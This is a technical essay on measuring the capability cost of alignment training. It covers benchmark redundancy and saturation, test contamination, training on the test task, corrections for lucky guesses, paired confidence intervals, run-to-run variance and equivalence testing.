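Here λᵢ is the share of the variation in scores along the i-th independent direction. ED would be 6 if six tests varied independently and equally, and 1 if they all ranked the models identically. The leaderboard's ED was 1.7. Two of its tests, MMLU-Pro and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), had a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average nearly counted the same ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth place. IFEval added the most independent information.

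These correlations describe differences between models, and many of those differences come from size. An alignment tax is a change within one model, and scores on two tests can both rise with model size without both falling after safety training. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and the reasoning test MuSR had a correlation of about +0.5 across all the models but −0.64 in a subset of 188 well-known ones. To find which tests are redundant for measuring a tax, a researcher would need to correlate the changes in score across many pairs of base and aligned models.

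### Tests with no room to move

A benchmark can also fail to register a change because its scores have no room to rise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and lie near the highest score yet reached. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the expected error, and rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, but keeping the questions private made no clear difference.

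A test that the best models have saturated can still be used to estimate the alignment tax for a weaker pair, provided both models' scores have room to rise or fall. Yuan's model got only two of the 160 JSON questions wrong before DPO, so it had almost no room to improve. Over the eight runs it lost 45 correct answers and gained none. If both models stay near the ceiling, the test may miss a real loss on harder questions.

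Benchmarks on which the base model scores near chance can hide capability loss. A base model that scores 27% on a four-option test is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so alignment can't lower its score much. A researcher could pull a suite's average loss towards zero by adding several such tests.

Testing models on a small subset of a benchmark saves money but makes small differences between them harder to detect. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that no method of selecting a small subset could consistently rank models less than 3 points apart on the full MMLU, or less than 6.5 points apart on GPQA. Many estimates of the alignment tax are smaller than these differences.

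### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

*Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking performance, cites the term "benchmark lottery", which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe how rankings depend on the choice of tasks. This dependence becomes a bias when researchers see the results before choosing the tasks. Suppose alignment has no effect on any of 20 tests, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Researchers could report an average gain of about 2.4 points from the best five tests, or an equal loss from the worst five, using only real scores.

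The measured change in alignment also depends on the choice of benchmark. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. The model then gave fewer harmful answers on one safety benchmark and more on another.

To avoid this, researchers should name the abilities they care about before choosing tests. The list should include abilities that post-training might harm, such as calibration or translation, as well as those it is meant to improve. Each ability needs several tests in different formats. If a model loses 8 points on one arithmetic test and nothing on two others, the researcher should suspect the first test's format before concluding that the model has become worse at arithmetic. A trial run on separate questions can show whether either model already scores near the maximum. *Automated Researchers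 Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* checks every method against the same fixed capability set, so nobody can pick the tests that suit a particular method.

Researchers should then report every test separately, including those that showed no change. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, for example, training a Llama model on a full set of preference data lowered its scores by 5.4 points on average, while training on a random selection from that set lowered them by 2.1. But on HumanEval, a programming test, the random selection led to a loss of 7.3 points and the full set to a loss of 3.7, so a developer of coding tools would prefer the full set despite its larger average loss.

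Yuan wrote down such a rule beforehand. If any of the three tasks failed the 5-point test, Yuan would drop the paper's headline claim that capability was preserved and report each task separately. Yuan had already seen pilot results for two of the eight seeds before settling the plan. The pass-or-fail results for the three tasks were the same on the other six seeds, with an average routing loss of 32.5 points.

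## Leaked test questions and training on the test task

Even a well-chosen benchmark measures ability only if training hasn't prepared either model for it. One way training can do this is through contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Contamination often happens by accident, because websites and code repositories reproduce benchmarks with their solutions, and pretraining crawls collect those pages. Another way is training on the test task, which means training on data that resembles a benchmark without containing its questions, such as other multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced this term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

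Both can happen in pretraining or in post-training, and the stage matters for the alignment tax. If b is the number of points that preparation adds to a model's score, then

observed gap = real loss + b_base − b_aligned

Suppose that without any preparation the base model would score 70 and the aligned model 66, a real loss of 4 points. These are some hypothetical cases:

| Preparation | b_base | b_aligned | Observed gap |
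|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in pretraining, recall unchanged by post-training | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Leak in pretraining, recall weaker after post-training | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Leak in pretraining, recall stronger after post-training | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Benchmark-like data in post-training only | 0 | 10 | −6 |

Test questions leaked into pretraining data raise both the base and aligned scores, and the effect cancels out only if post-training doesn't change how well the model recalls them. Benchmark-like data in post-training raises only the aligned score, and here it turns a loss of 4 points into an apparent gain of 6. This is probably common, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that many influential instruction-tuning datasets contain benchmark training data. Some developers now put instruction data into pretraining too, which gives the base model part of the same advantage.

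### Finishing a question from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leaks by showing models only the first part of a problem. They let the model continue and counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. These are the percentages for two base models that saw the first 60% of each problem:

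| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B, exact text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Given part of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of MATH-500, but for none of the problems in the two newest sets. This is very hard to explain without a leak. The table omits Llama's answers because this base model solved only 1.6% of the complete MATH-500 problems in the same set-up, so its failure on partial ones is weak evidence about what it had memorized.

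Averaged over 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 when given the whole problem and 14.2% when given only the first 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it scored 6.9% with the whole problem and zero with the first 40%. Most of its AIME 2024 score therefore didn't depend on having the whole problem.

The test results are harder to interpret when models are given more of each problem. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, presumably because competition problems often end in stock phrases. A tester therefore needs to cut each problem off early and run the same test on new problems for comparison.

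For an alignment tax, the important question is whether post-training changes this recall. Wu and colleagues ran the test on several pairs of base and post-trained models, without a chat template. These are the MATH-500 results with 60% of each problem:

| Model | Exact text, base | Exact text, post-trained | Correct answer, base | Correct answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8 | 5.2 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
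| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 5.8 | 42.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | not reported | 30.8 | 31.2 |

The Qwen3 models recalled much less after post-training. For Qwen3-14B, this probably reflects weaker recall of MATH-500, not just a tendency to respond to a fragment instead of finishing it. The post-trained model could still finish questions when given 80% of the text of AIME 2025 problems, some of which have endings that are easy to guess. It completed four exactly, and its base model completed three. A lower MATH-500 score after such post-training could therefore partly reflect forgotten test questions rather than lost capability. The Qwen2.5-7B pair shows no such change, so the correction can't be the same for every model.

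The prompt format also affects recall. Adding a chat template cut the share of partial problems answered correctly from 53.6% to 20.2% for the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 31.2% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Testing each model in its native format therefore puts the base model in the format where its recall is higher, which makes the alignment tax look larger.

None of these figures measures how many points a leak adds to a score, because a model may have been able to solve the memorized problems anyway. To study RL without leaked questions, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards, which had raised its MATH-500 score considerably, gave no reliable improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains from random rewards came from memorized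 test questions.

Their evidence for the leak is stronger than their evidence for that conclusion. The arithmetic problems were new, but they also had no words to interpret, and their answers were long decimals that the reward graded by closeness. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage or Method?* that many surprising RL results appear only on tasks where the model already has a high pass@k. Even without a leak, that could explain why random rewards helped on MATH-500 but not on long calculations.

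### When the training questions are as good as the test

Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of similar questions that developers may freely use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared RL on the training split with RL on the test questions themselves. They define the oracle performance gap as

OPG = (score after training on test − score after training on train) / score after training on test

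with both models taking the same test. A large gap would mean that seeing the test questions gives a big advantage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |

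Training on legitimate practice problems raised the scores almost exactly as much as training on leaked test questions did. A developer who includes MATH's training problems in post-training can truthfully report that no test question leaked, but the aligned model's score may still rise by 5 points relative to the base model's. That increase would hide a 5-point loss in capability.

The starting model belongs to a family that had probably already memorized part of the MATH test, so further training on those questions might add little. Chen and colleagues reply that RL did improve the scores, but this doesn't rule out partial memorization. Their better evidence is that the gap also stayed small for Llama-3-8B and on tests of medicine and logic.

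The result also depends on the kind of training. The same model, fine-tuned to imitate solutions instead, scored 42.0% on MATH after training on worked solutions from the training split and 64.2% after training on the test split. In RL, a model gets feedback only on whether its answer was right, which may give it less opportunity to memorize particular questions. RL on a tenth of the training split was enough to reach 73.6%, so much of the gain may come from better habits in answering this type of question.

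Training helps less on problems that are less similar to the training set. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five sets of 80, ordered by how much their meaning differed from the training set. The gain shrank from 7.25 points on the nearest set to 1.25 on the fourth, and the model lost 2.5 points on the farthest. That loss is two questions and could be chance, but the decline across the sets is clear. Testing the same ability in an unfamiliar style is therefore a useful check on an apparent gain from post-training.

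### Fresh, held-out and altered questions

Questions written after both models' training data ended prevent contamination. A base model whose data ends in December can't have seen an exam from January, but its aligned version may have if post-training used data collected until June. New questions can also be easier or harder than old ones, so a drop in scores from one year's exam to the next doesn't prove a leak. It is more useful to compare the base-minus-aligned gap on the old exam with the gap on the new one.

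A benchmark's owner keeps held-out questions private or releases them only under restrictions. They are safer than public questions as long as every developer respects the restrictions and nobody stores the questions while testing a model. Developers can still train on similar questions, whether the test uses fresh or held-out ones.

Altered, or perturbed, questions are existing questions with new numbers, names or conditions, so that a memorized answer is wrong. But the alteration can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original. Changing "120 kilometres in 2 hours" to "119 kilometres in 2.3 hours" keeps the method the same but makes the division harder.

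Chen and colleagues altered MATH problems more drastically by replacing a mathematical rule with a false one, such as a different order of operations. Their 7-billion-parameter RL model scored 74.8% on the normal problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. They see this as a sign that the model recites instead of reasoning. Three doctoral students checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so broken questions explain little of the drop. But the drop can't be attributed to memorized test questions, because people also find it hard to follow an unfamiliar rule against a lifelong habit. It also can't be attributed to RL, because the published comparison has no score for the model before RL.

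A tester can partly correct for this by giving both models the original and the altered questions. Suppose the base model scores 80% on the original questions and 66% on the altered ones, while the aligned model scores 74% and 68%. The apparent effect of alignment changes from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2. If the alteration changed the difficulty by the same amount for both models, recall had raised the base model's score by 8 points more than the aligned model's. That assumption is easier to defend when the alteration changes names than when it changes rules.

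### Giving every model the same practice

Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is usually impossible to find out how much a model has trained on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before the test, with enough examples that earlier training on the task no longer matters.

One study compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The study then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning,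 which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar examples.

To check that the method works, the researchers created the problem deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the larger old models on the task data, and the copies' scores differed from those of the released models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned both groups further in the same way, the differences fell to 0.6 points.

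Another experiment separates the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. ARC, a science test, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, usually score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each answer. Scored this way, newer models had almost no advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU reduced their lead on that test from 6.8 points to less than one. Memorized questions should have helped in either format, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

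Choosing a newer or more protected test doesn't solve this problem. On GPQA, whose owners restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, a recent reasoning test, newer models led by about 1.5 points. The lead almost vanished after the same multiple-choice fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, possibly because the practice questions mostly had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten.

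The results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models followed the same pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers of early chat models, such as Llama 2 Chat, cared mainly about which replies people preferred, while developers of later models explicitly use post-training to raise benchmark scores. If so, the measured alignment tax could have shrunk over those years without alignment training doing any less damage.

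### Do the rankings agree after fine-tuning?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions. They trained only a small set of added weights, tried three learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.

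They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Without fine-tuning, the average agreement was 0.52 on Kendall's tau. Five solved examples in the prompt raised it to 0.61, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.76. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Average agreement with the other tests improved most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, rising from 0.23 to 0.74. Before fine-tuning, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B ranked second on NQ-Open and the instruction-tuned version ranked 24th. Afterwards they ranked third and fourth. A tester who had used only the first ranking might have reported a large alignment tax, even though the instruction-tuned model had probably just phrased its answers in a way the scoring program rejected.

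However, much of the agreement comes from comparing models of very different sizes. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised agreement only from 0.19 to 0.28. A base model and its aligned version have the same size and pretraining, so a tester can't assume that a gap between them on one benchmark will appear on the others.

Zhang and colleagues' results are weak evidence of a small alignment tax, though the study was not designed to measure one. They combined the scores after fine-tuning into a single measure that captures 86% of the variation between models. The base model ranks above its instruction-tuned version on this measure in 17 of 24 pairs, even though the researchers gave the instruction-tuned models an advantage by fine-tuning them with and without a chat template and keeping the better result. But most pairs are close together in the ranking, and a fair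 coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Pairs from the same family also aren't independent.

### Practice can repair the damage

Fine-tuning both models on the same data makes the task and the answer format familiar to both, which removes several of the biases in ordinary comparisons. For an alignment tax, the trouble is that it can also restore what alignment training damaged. Here is a hypothetical result:

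| | Base model | Aligned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| After fine-tuning | 78 | 77 | 1 |

The aligned model may have had the ability all along and needed practice with the format, or it may have lost the ability and relearned it from the practice questions. The four scores would be the same in either case. In Yuan's experiment, for instance, a model learned to route queries from a few hundred examples, and preference training then lowered its score on that task by 30 points. A few hundred more examples would probably restore the skill, and a test after fine-tuning would then show almost no loss, even though the model as released would route queries badly.

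The fine-tuning can also lower a model's accuracy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this happened with Llama 3 8B and several other models until they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH questions paired with only the final answers, its score fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. A recipe that suits the base model better than the aligned one creates a gap that alignment didn't cause. Each model therefore needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of tries.

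A model that memorized test questions during post-training will probably still remember many of them after being fine-tuned on others, so the final test should also use fresh questions.

The method measures a model's potential, meaning its score after further training on the task. A developer who plans to adapt a model can use it to check whether the aligned version is a worse starting point than the base version. A gap that remains after careful fine-tuning is good evidence of a loss that this amount of training can't repair. If the gap disappears, either the training repaired the loss or there was no loss to begin with.

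Testing the models at several stages of fine-tuning gives some indication of whether the fine-tuning taught the format or retaught the task. A gap that closes after 50 examples probably came from the format, since 50 examples can teach a layout but not much mathematics. If the gap takes 50,000 examples to close, it is more likely that the model relearned the mathematics. Soft-prompt tuning is another check, because it is less able to teach the task again.

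## Averages, lucky guesses and random variation

Even when two models have had the same preparation for a test, their average scores can match while they get different questions right. Suppose a base model and its aligned version each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. They may have answered the same 700, or the aligned model may have lost 110 of them and gained 110 others. The gap is zero either way, because

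observed gap = share of questions that went from right to wrong − share that went from wrong to right

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted both kinds of change for nearly 30 combinations of a starting model and further training. They call the first kind forgetting and the second backward transfer. Their first version, released in October 2025, used 12 benchmarks, which they divided by subject into nearly 100 smaller tests. The 2026 version adds six sets of mathematics problems without answer options. Every model answered at temperature 0.6, with at least three runs per test.

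### What instruction tuning lost and gained

The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much an average can hide. These are percentages of questions, after a correction for lucky guesses:

| Subject | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | −2.2 |
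| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | −4.3 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | −6.1 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | −9.2 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 | −12.0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 11.4 | −0.6 |

An evaluator who looked only at the total would report that instruction tuning changed almost nothing. The Qwen2.5 models followed a similar pattern, losing most in culture and general knowledge and gaining most in mathematics. Larger models lost less, with total right-to-wrong changes falling from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion.

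Other kinds of training gave a wider range of results. The Qwen2.5 models lost 6% to 8% of questions after further pretraining on code. Instruction-tuned models lost 3% to 8% after training on a small set of reasoning examples and 1% to 29% after training on large sets. The losses tended to be greatest when the large sets covered only mathematics or code. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning.

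The subject labels are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BBH, one about sports and one about film recommendations. "General knowledge" includes an object-counting task and a reading test for children. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests partly by how similar their losses and gains were, which makes the subjects look more distinct than if the groups had been fixed beforehand.

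The prompts also differed. Base models got solved examples, while instruction-tuned models got a chat template and an instruction to reason step by step. On MMLU, the base models' examples contained no reasoning. Most of the tests in the mathematics, science and liberal arts groups come from MMLU, so some of the gains there probably come from writing out the steps. The culture tasks aren't from MMLU, which may exaggerate the contrast between subjects.

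Harmon and colleagues caution that a "forgotten" answer may only be harder to elicit, and that many gains reflect answers becoming easier to elicit. Some of the code-trained models answered with a number when the prompt asked for a letter, or embedded the answer in a program. Using a language model to extract the answers corrected the worst of these cases but didn't change the overall pattern.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

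Some changes happen by luck. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may be right before training and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy a gets this share of questions right by luck:

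lucky share = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

They estimate the right-to-wrong changes that luck would produce as

chance changes = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract this from the count, replacing any negative result with zero. Their formula for wrong-to-right changes gives the same number. The correction therefore lowers both counts equally and leaves the difference between them alone, unless one of them hits zero.

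The formula subtracts too little. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test before and after training, with no change in what it knows. By the assumption above, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. A guess is right the first time with probability 1/4 and wrong the second time with probability 3/4, so 26.7 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of questions go from right to wrong by chance, and another 5% go from wrong to right. The formula subtracts only 20/3 × 0.20 = 1.3 points, so the remaining 3.7 points would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

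The formula's second factor mistakenly gives a guessed question the same 20% chance of a later wrong answer as any other question. A second guess is wrong 75% of the time.

A better correction follows from a model of before-and-after tests for people. Cor and Sood, in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, write down how often someone who guesses both times will be right or wrong on each occasion. They assume that nobody forgets during the study, which wouldn't suit this purpose, but their equations still work without that assumption if the chance of a lucky guess is 1/k. Under this model, only questions guessed both times can be wrong both times, and for every k − 1 of those, one goes from right to wrong by luck. So

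chance changes = share of questions wrong both times / (k − 1)

In the example, the model gets 15% of questions wrong both before and after training, and a third of that gives the correct figure of 5%. Harmon and colleagues in effect replace the 15% with the product of the two error rates, 20% × 20% = 4%. That would be right only if missing a question before training made a model no more or less likely to miss it afterward.

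Their worked example contains a separate error. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, and they say raw forgetting of 10% becomes "only about 6%" after the correction. But their formula subtracts 20/3 × 0.30 = 2 points, which leaves 8%. The 2026 version repeats the 6% figure.

Raw forgetting of exactly 10% would also require that no question went from wrong to right, which is very unlikely if the model guesses. If the model forgets some answers and learns no new ones, the share of questions it knows the answer to falls from 73.3% to 60%, with 15% of questions going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. On a four-option test, the model still guesses a quarter of the forgotten answers correctly, so accuracy falls by only three quarters of the loss in knowledge. Here, a 13.3-point loss of knowledge lowers accuracy by 10 points.

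The error inflates the published figures more when the models' guesses are more random. If every test had four options and Llama 3.1 8B guessed afresh each time, nearly 5 of its 10.8 points of forgetting could be luck that the formula failed to remove. But models seem to repeat their guesses. Harmon and colleagues suspect that RL barely changed Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. If it had guessed afresh each time, it would have shown about 3% apparent forgetting after their correction, but they measured 1.3%.

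They also ran a check that doesn't use the formula, counting only questions on which each model gave the same result, right or wrong, in two runs. This removes most random guesses. The pattern stayed the same, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the forgetting, though the percentages remain uncertain by a few points. The differences in the last column of the table don't depend on the correction.

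A tester can also measure the noise by running the unchanged model twice. Researchers who compress models to save memory already do something similar. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposes reporting "flips", the share of answers that change between right and wrong, alongside the compressed model's accuracy. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and question orders to count the answers that change without compression. This baseline is probably too low for an aligned model, because training can change which option a model tends to pick when guessing.

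### Comparing the models question by question

Matching the answers also gives a more precise estimate of the average gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions its makers might have written, so another sample would have given a different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval.

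If a tester has only the two average scores, the standard error of their difference is

SE_unpaired = √(SE_base² + SE_aligned²)

But some questions are hard for both models, and a sample with many of them lowers both scores together. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question first, so the shared difficulty cancels. When every answer is right or wrong, Miller's formula reduces to

SE_paired = √((d − g²) / n)

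where d is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong, g is the observed gap and n is the number of questions.

Suppose the base model scores 70% on 1,000 questions and the aligned model scores 68%. Only the base model is right on 60 of the questions, and only the aligned model is right on 40. The paired standard error of the 2-point gap is 1.0 point, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from just above zero to 4 points. The unpaired standard error is 2.1 points, which gives an interval from a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss. Both calculations use the same answers, but only the paired one gives much reason to think that there is a loss.

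Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. If the two models disagree on 10% of questions and their scores are close, a standard error of half a point requires 0.10 / 0.005² = 4,000 questions. If they answer separate sets of questions and both score about 70%, it requires 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.005² = 16,800 questions for each model. Base and aligned models can disagree on more than 10% of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected changes add up to 22%, which would raise the paired requirement to almost 9,000 questions.

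A standard error of half a point isn't enough to detect a half-point loss reliably. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to find a true difference of δ, which for one right-or-wrong answer per question is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

The first number sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the second sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. At 10% disagreement, detecting a 2-point loss requires about 2,000 questions, and detecting a 1-point loss requires about 7,800.

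When a model's answers vary, asking each question several times lets a tester detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. More answers than that help little because the test still has only 198 questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the model's behaviour. Lowering it can also turn questions that the model gets right half the time into ones it always gets right or always gets wrong, which makes the score depend more on which questions the test contains.

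Related questions measure a model's ability less precisely than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, the reading test from the InstructGPT comparison, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get them all wrong. Miller analysed 9,622 DROP questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the shared passages.

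### Running the test again

A model that samples its answers gets a different score on each run of a test. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured this variation for nine reasoning models on mathematics tests such as the 30-question AIME 2024.

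| What changed between runs | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | about 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | about 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes improbable tokens | about 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The paper describes the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the top of that range is too high. A score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the paper's main results list standard deviations mostly between 3 and 8 points on AIME 2024. The 15 points is more plausibly the difference between a good run and a bad one.

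Random variation between runs can be large enough to ruin a comparison. Over ten runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Open-RS2, an RL-trained version, averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7. If a tester runs each model once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 9 points, more than three times the 2.6-point gap between the averages. A single pair of runs could easily show Open-RS2 scoring 10 points lower than the original model or 15 points higher.

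*A Sober Look* recommends at least ten runs on small tests. For the DeepSeek model, ten runs reduce the error from sampling to about 1.5 points. If the aim is to estimate the model's ability on competition problems in general, the choice of these 30 questions adds an error of roughly 7 points, which more runs don't reduce. Pairing removes part of that error from a comparison, and a larger test reduces the rest.

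### Running the training again

All of these reruns test the same finished weights. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so repeating it with a new seed produces a different model. The routing losses in Yuan's experiment varied by 28 points across eight training seeds, whereas noise in the 160-question test alone would typically have produced a range of about 11 points.

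A claim about one released model, such as "this aligned model is worse at arithmetic than its base", requires enough questions and enough answers to each. A claim about a method, such as "preference training harms arithmetic", also requires several training runs. If the true loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an estimate from a single run has a standard error of at least 3 points, even with a million questions. *A Sober Look* repeated the evaluations but not the training, so its error bars apply only to the models it tested.

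### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show "no tax"

Papers often report that a safety method caused no significant drop in capability. This means only that the data are compatible with no drop. Results from a small or noisy test can also be compatible with a large drop, so a test with too few questions can easily miss a real one.

An equivalence test asks for positive evidence that any difference is small. The tester first sets a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable. If the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin on both sides, the models count as equivalent. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. Here are four hypothetical results with a margin of 2 points, where the models disagree on 20% of questions:

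| Questions | Observed gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | −4.2 to 8.2 | −3.2 to 7.2 | not significant, but not equivalent either |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 1.2 | equivalent |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.3 to 1.7 | a real loss, but within the margin |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 3.7 | a loss larger than the margin |

A significance test alone would label the first two results "no significant difference", although the first is consistent with an 8-point loss. It would label the last two significant losses, although only one is large enough to matter by the tester's own standard. Someone who cares only about losses can use just the upper end of the 90% interval.

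Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because someone who has already seen an interval that ends at 4.8 points can decide that 5 points is acceptable. Yuan avoided this by setting the 5-point margin in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its bounds beforehand, and it compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. The intervals also have to be accurate, and the paper cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

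Showing that a tax is small takes a lot of questions. If the true gap is zero and the models disagree on 20% of questions, an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 2 points requires about 4,300 questions, and within 1 point about 17,000. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, enough for the 2-point margin but not the 1-point margin. On MATH-500, with one answer per question, the narrowest margin with the same chance of success is about 6 points.

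A model can also pass the test when its gains and losses cancel out. With enough questions, Llama 3.1 8B would probably pass at a 2-point margin, because its gains and losses differ by less than a point, even though it went from right to wrong on about a tenth of the questions. To support a claim that alignment left a model's knowledge intact, a tester would need a second margin, limiting how far the share of questions that go from right to wrong can exceed the share in reruns of the base model.

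## Separating alignment from the rest of post-training

Suppose a tester has matched the prompts, checked the extractor and asked enough questions, and the aligned model still scores lower than its base. Something between the two models lowered the score, but it need not be alignment training, because developers change many things at once. The post-training data in *Alignment Pretraining* is a good example. Its researchers used a public collection of 2.15 million conversations, which breaks down like this:

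| Kind of data | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 22% |
| Code | 15% |
| Chat | 14% |
| Mathematics | 13% |
| Tool use | 11% |
| Following precise instructions | 6% |
| Safety | 5% |
| Science, other languages and the rest | 14% |

They also added multiple-choice questions in chat format, then trained on about 260,000 preference pairs, a tenth of them about safety. The base-minus-aligned gap measures the effect of all this together, which can mislead in either direction. Here are two hypothetical cases, in which the control model has had the same post-training without the alignment data:

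| | Base | Control | Aligned | Base minus aligned | Control minus aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | 60 | 69 | 66 | −6 | 3 |
| False cost | 70 | 65 | 65 | 5 | 0 |

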